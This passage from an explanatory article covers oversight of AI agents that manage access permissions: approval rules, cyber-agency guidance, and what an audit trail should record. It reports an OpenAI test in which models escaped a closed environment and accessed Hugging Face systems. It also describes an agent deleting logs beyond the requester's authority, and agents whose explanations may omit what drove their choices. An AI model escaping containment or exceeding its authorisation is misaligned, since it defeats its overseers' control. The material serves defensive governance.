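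The people who design or operate the system, not the agent, should decide when approval is necessary. Under this rule, a model could not rate its own proposal as low-risk and then carry it out. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also advise against letting agents change their own privileges, and recommend holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.

In one scenario from the guidance, an employee asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because its permissions allow it, even though the employee isn't authorized to delete the logs. An approver who sees only "install security patch" would miss the deletion, so the system should list each action separately.

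Under the guidance, software should immediately reduce an agent's permissions if the agent behaves unexpectedly. For actions with moderate stakes, several agents could approve each other's work, while high-stakes actions would also need a person's approval. Agents that review each other can miss the same errors, so an organization should first test them with planted errors, as it would a human reviewer.

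The agencies are less clear about whether agents should manage sensitive access. They recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, yet they spend much of the document explaining how to control high-impact actions. Taken literally, the recommendation would stop an agent from managing access to customer records even if someone approved each change. A reasonable compromise is to give the agent read-only access so it can investigate and propose such changes, and have a separate tool make them after approval.

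In a later statement, published in July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) is more positive about agents in cyber defense. It recommends starting with lower-risk uses and expanding an agent's autonomy as confidence grows. It still calls for approval of higher-risk activities, and says people should be able to review an agent's actions and reverse them where necessary.

The agency was responding to an OpenAI test in which models exploited an unknown vulnerability to get out of a closed environment and reach the internet, then accessed the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The test is a reason not to rely only on a closed environment. But OpenAI had deliberately turned off safeguards that normally restrict such activity, so the test doesn't show how often an agent with those safeguards would misuse its access.

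### What to record about an automatic change

An audit trail has to let someone reconstruct a change without relying on anyone's memory. Article 12 of the EU regulation requires financial firms to log events related to access control, identity management and changes. Firms must also protect the logs from tampering, detect failures in logging and synchronize their systems' clocks. NIST's control AU-3 covers the basic contents of a record: the type of event, when and where it occurred, its source, its outcome and the identities involved.

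A record that met these requirements would show that the finance role's permission was removed, but not necessarily why the model chose to remove it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend recording user prompts, tool calls, memory use, reasoning, decisions and the information an agent retrieved. The following record combines these requirements with details that would help in the invented bank example.

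| What to record | Entry for the finance role |
|---|---|
| Time and change number | 02:00:07 UTC, April 9; change 4187 |
| Who or what acted | The agent's own identity, its software and model versions, and the scheduled job that started it |
| Exact target | The finance role's policy and the invoice archive |
| Setting before and after | Full text of both policies, with the requests that the new one denies |
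| Authority for the change | The approved class and its version, or the approver's name and time of approval |
| Instructions given to the model | The full prompt, including company rules and remembered cases |
| Evidence | The usage query, its 90-day window, the age of the data and the result |
| Model's stated grounds | "No use in 90 days; no owner exception found" |
| Checks and uncertainty | Syntax check passed; owner not contacted; yearly use not checked |
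| Expected and actual outcome | Archive access removed; no errors in the first hour |
| Fallback | Saved policy, steps to restore it and the person responsible |
| Later events | Complaints, subsequent approval, changes by others and any reversal |

The entry for checks and uncertainty shows that the agent had no information about yearly jobs, which a record of only successful checks would omit.

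A model's explanation for a change is weaker evidence than the material it used, because a plausible explanation can leave out what actually influenced the choice. The reviewer should therefore compare the explanation with the prompt, the tool results and the changed setting. For example, if the explanation refers to 90 days of usage data but the query covered only 30, the reviewer could find the error by checking the saved query.

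The audit trail needs to keep the model's original output, because running the model again may not reproduce it. The agencies warn that agents can act differently even when their prompts appear identical. The live data will also have changed by the time somebody investigates, so the trail needs a copy of the relevant results or a reference to a version that nobody can alter.

Recording everything can also expose credentials. Microsoft's Entra lockouts began after refresh tokens ended up in internal logs, and one of its agents copied a customer's credential into a report. The logging system should remove passwords and tokens before saving a record, and keep only an identifier that shows which credential the agent used. Only people who need the remaining details should have access to them, since a full list of permissions and failed checks would help an attacker.

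The agent shouldn't be able to edit the record of its own actions. The agencies recommend keeping agents in environments with no write access to logs. A separate gateway can record each request before passing it to the cloud provider, and the provider's logs can confirm what happened. If the gateway stops logging, it should also stop passing on changes, except for emergency lockouts that the company has decided to allow in that situation.

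The EU regulation lets firms set how long they keep these logs, taking into account the logs' purpose and the firm's risks. In the finance example, a firm that deleted them after 90 days would lose the record in July, six months before the January job failed. Keeping them for at least 13 months would cover a full yearly cycle and leave a few weeks to investigate. The engineer could then search for changes that affected the archive, find change 4187, check that nobody had since removed the permission for a different reason, and restore it from the saved policy.
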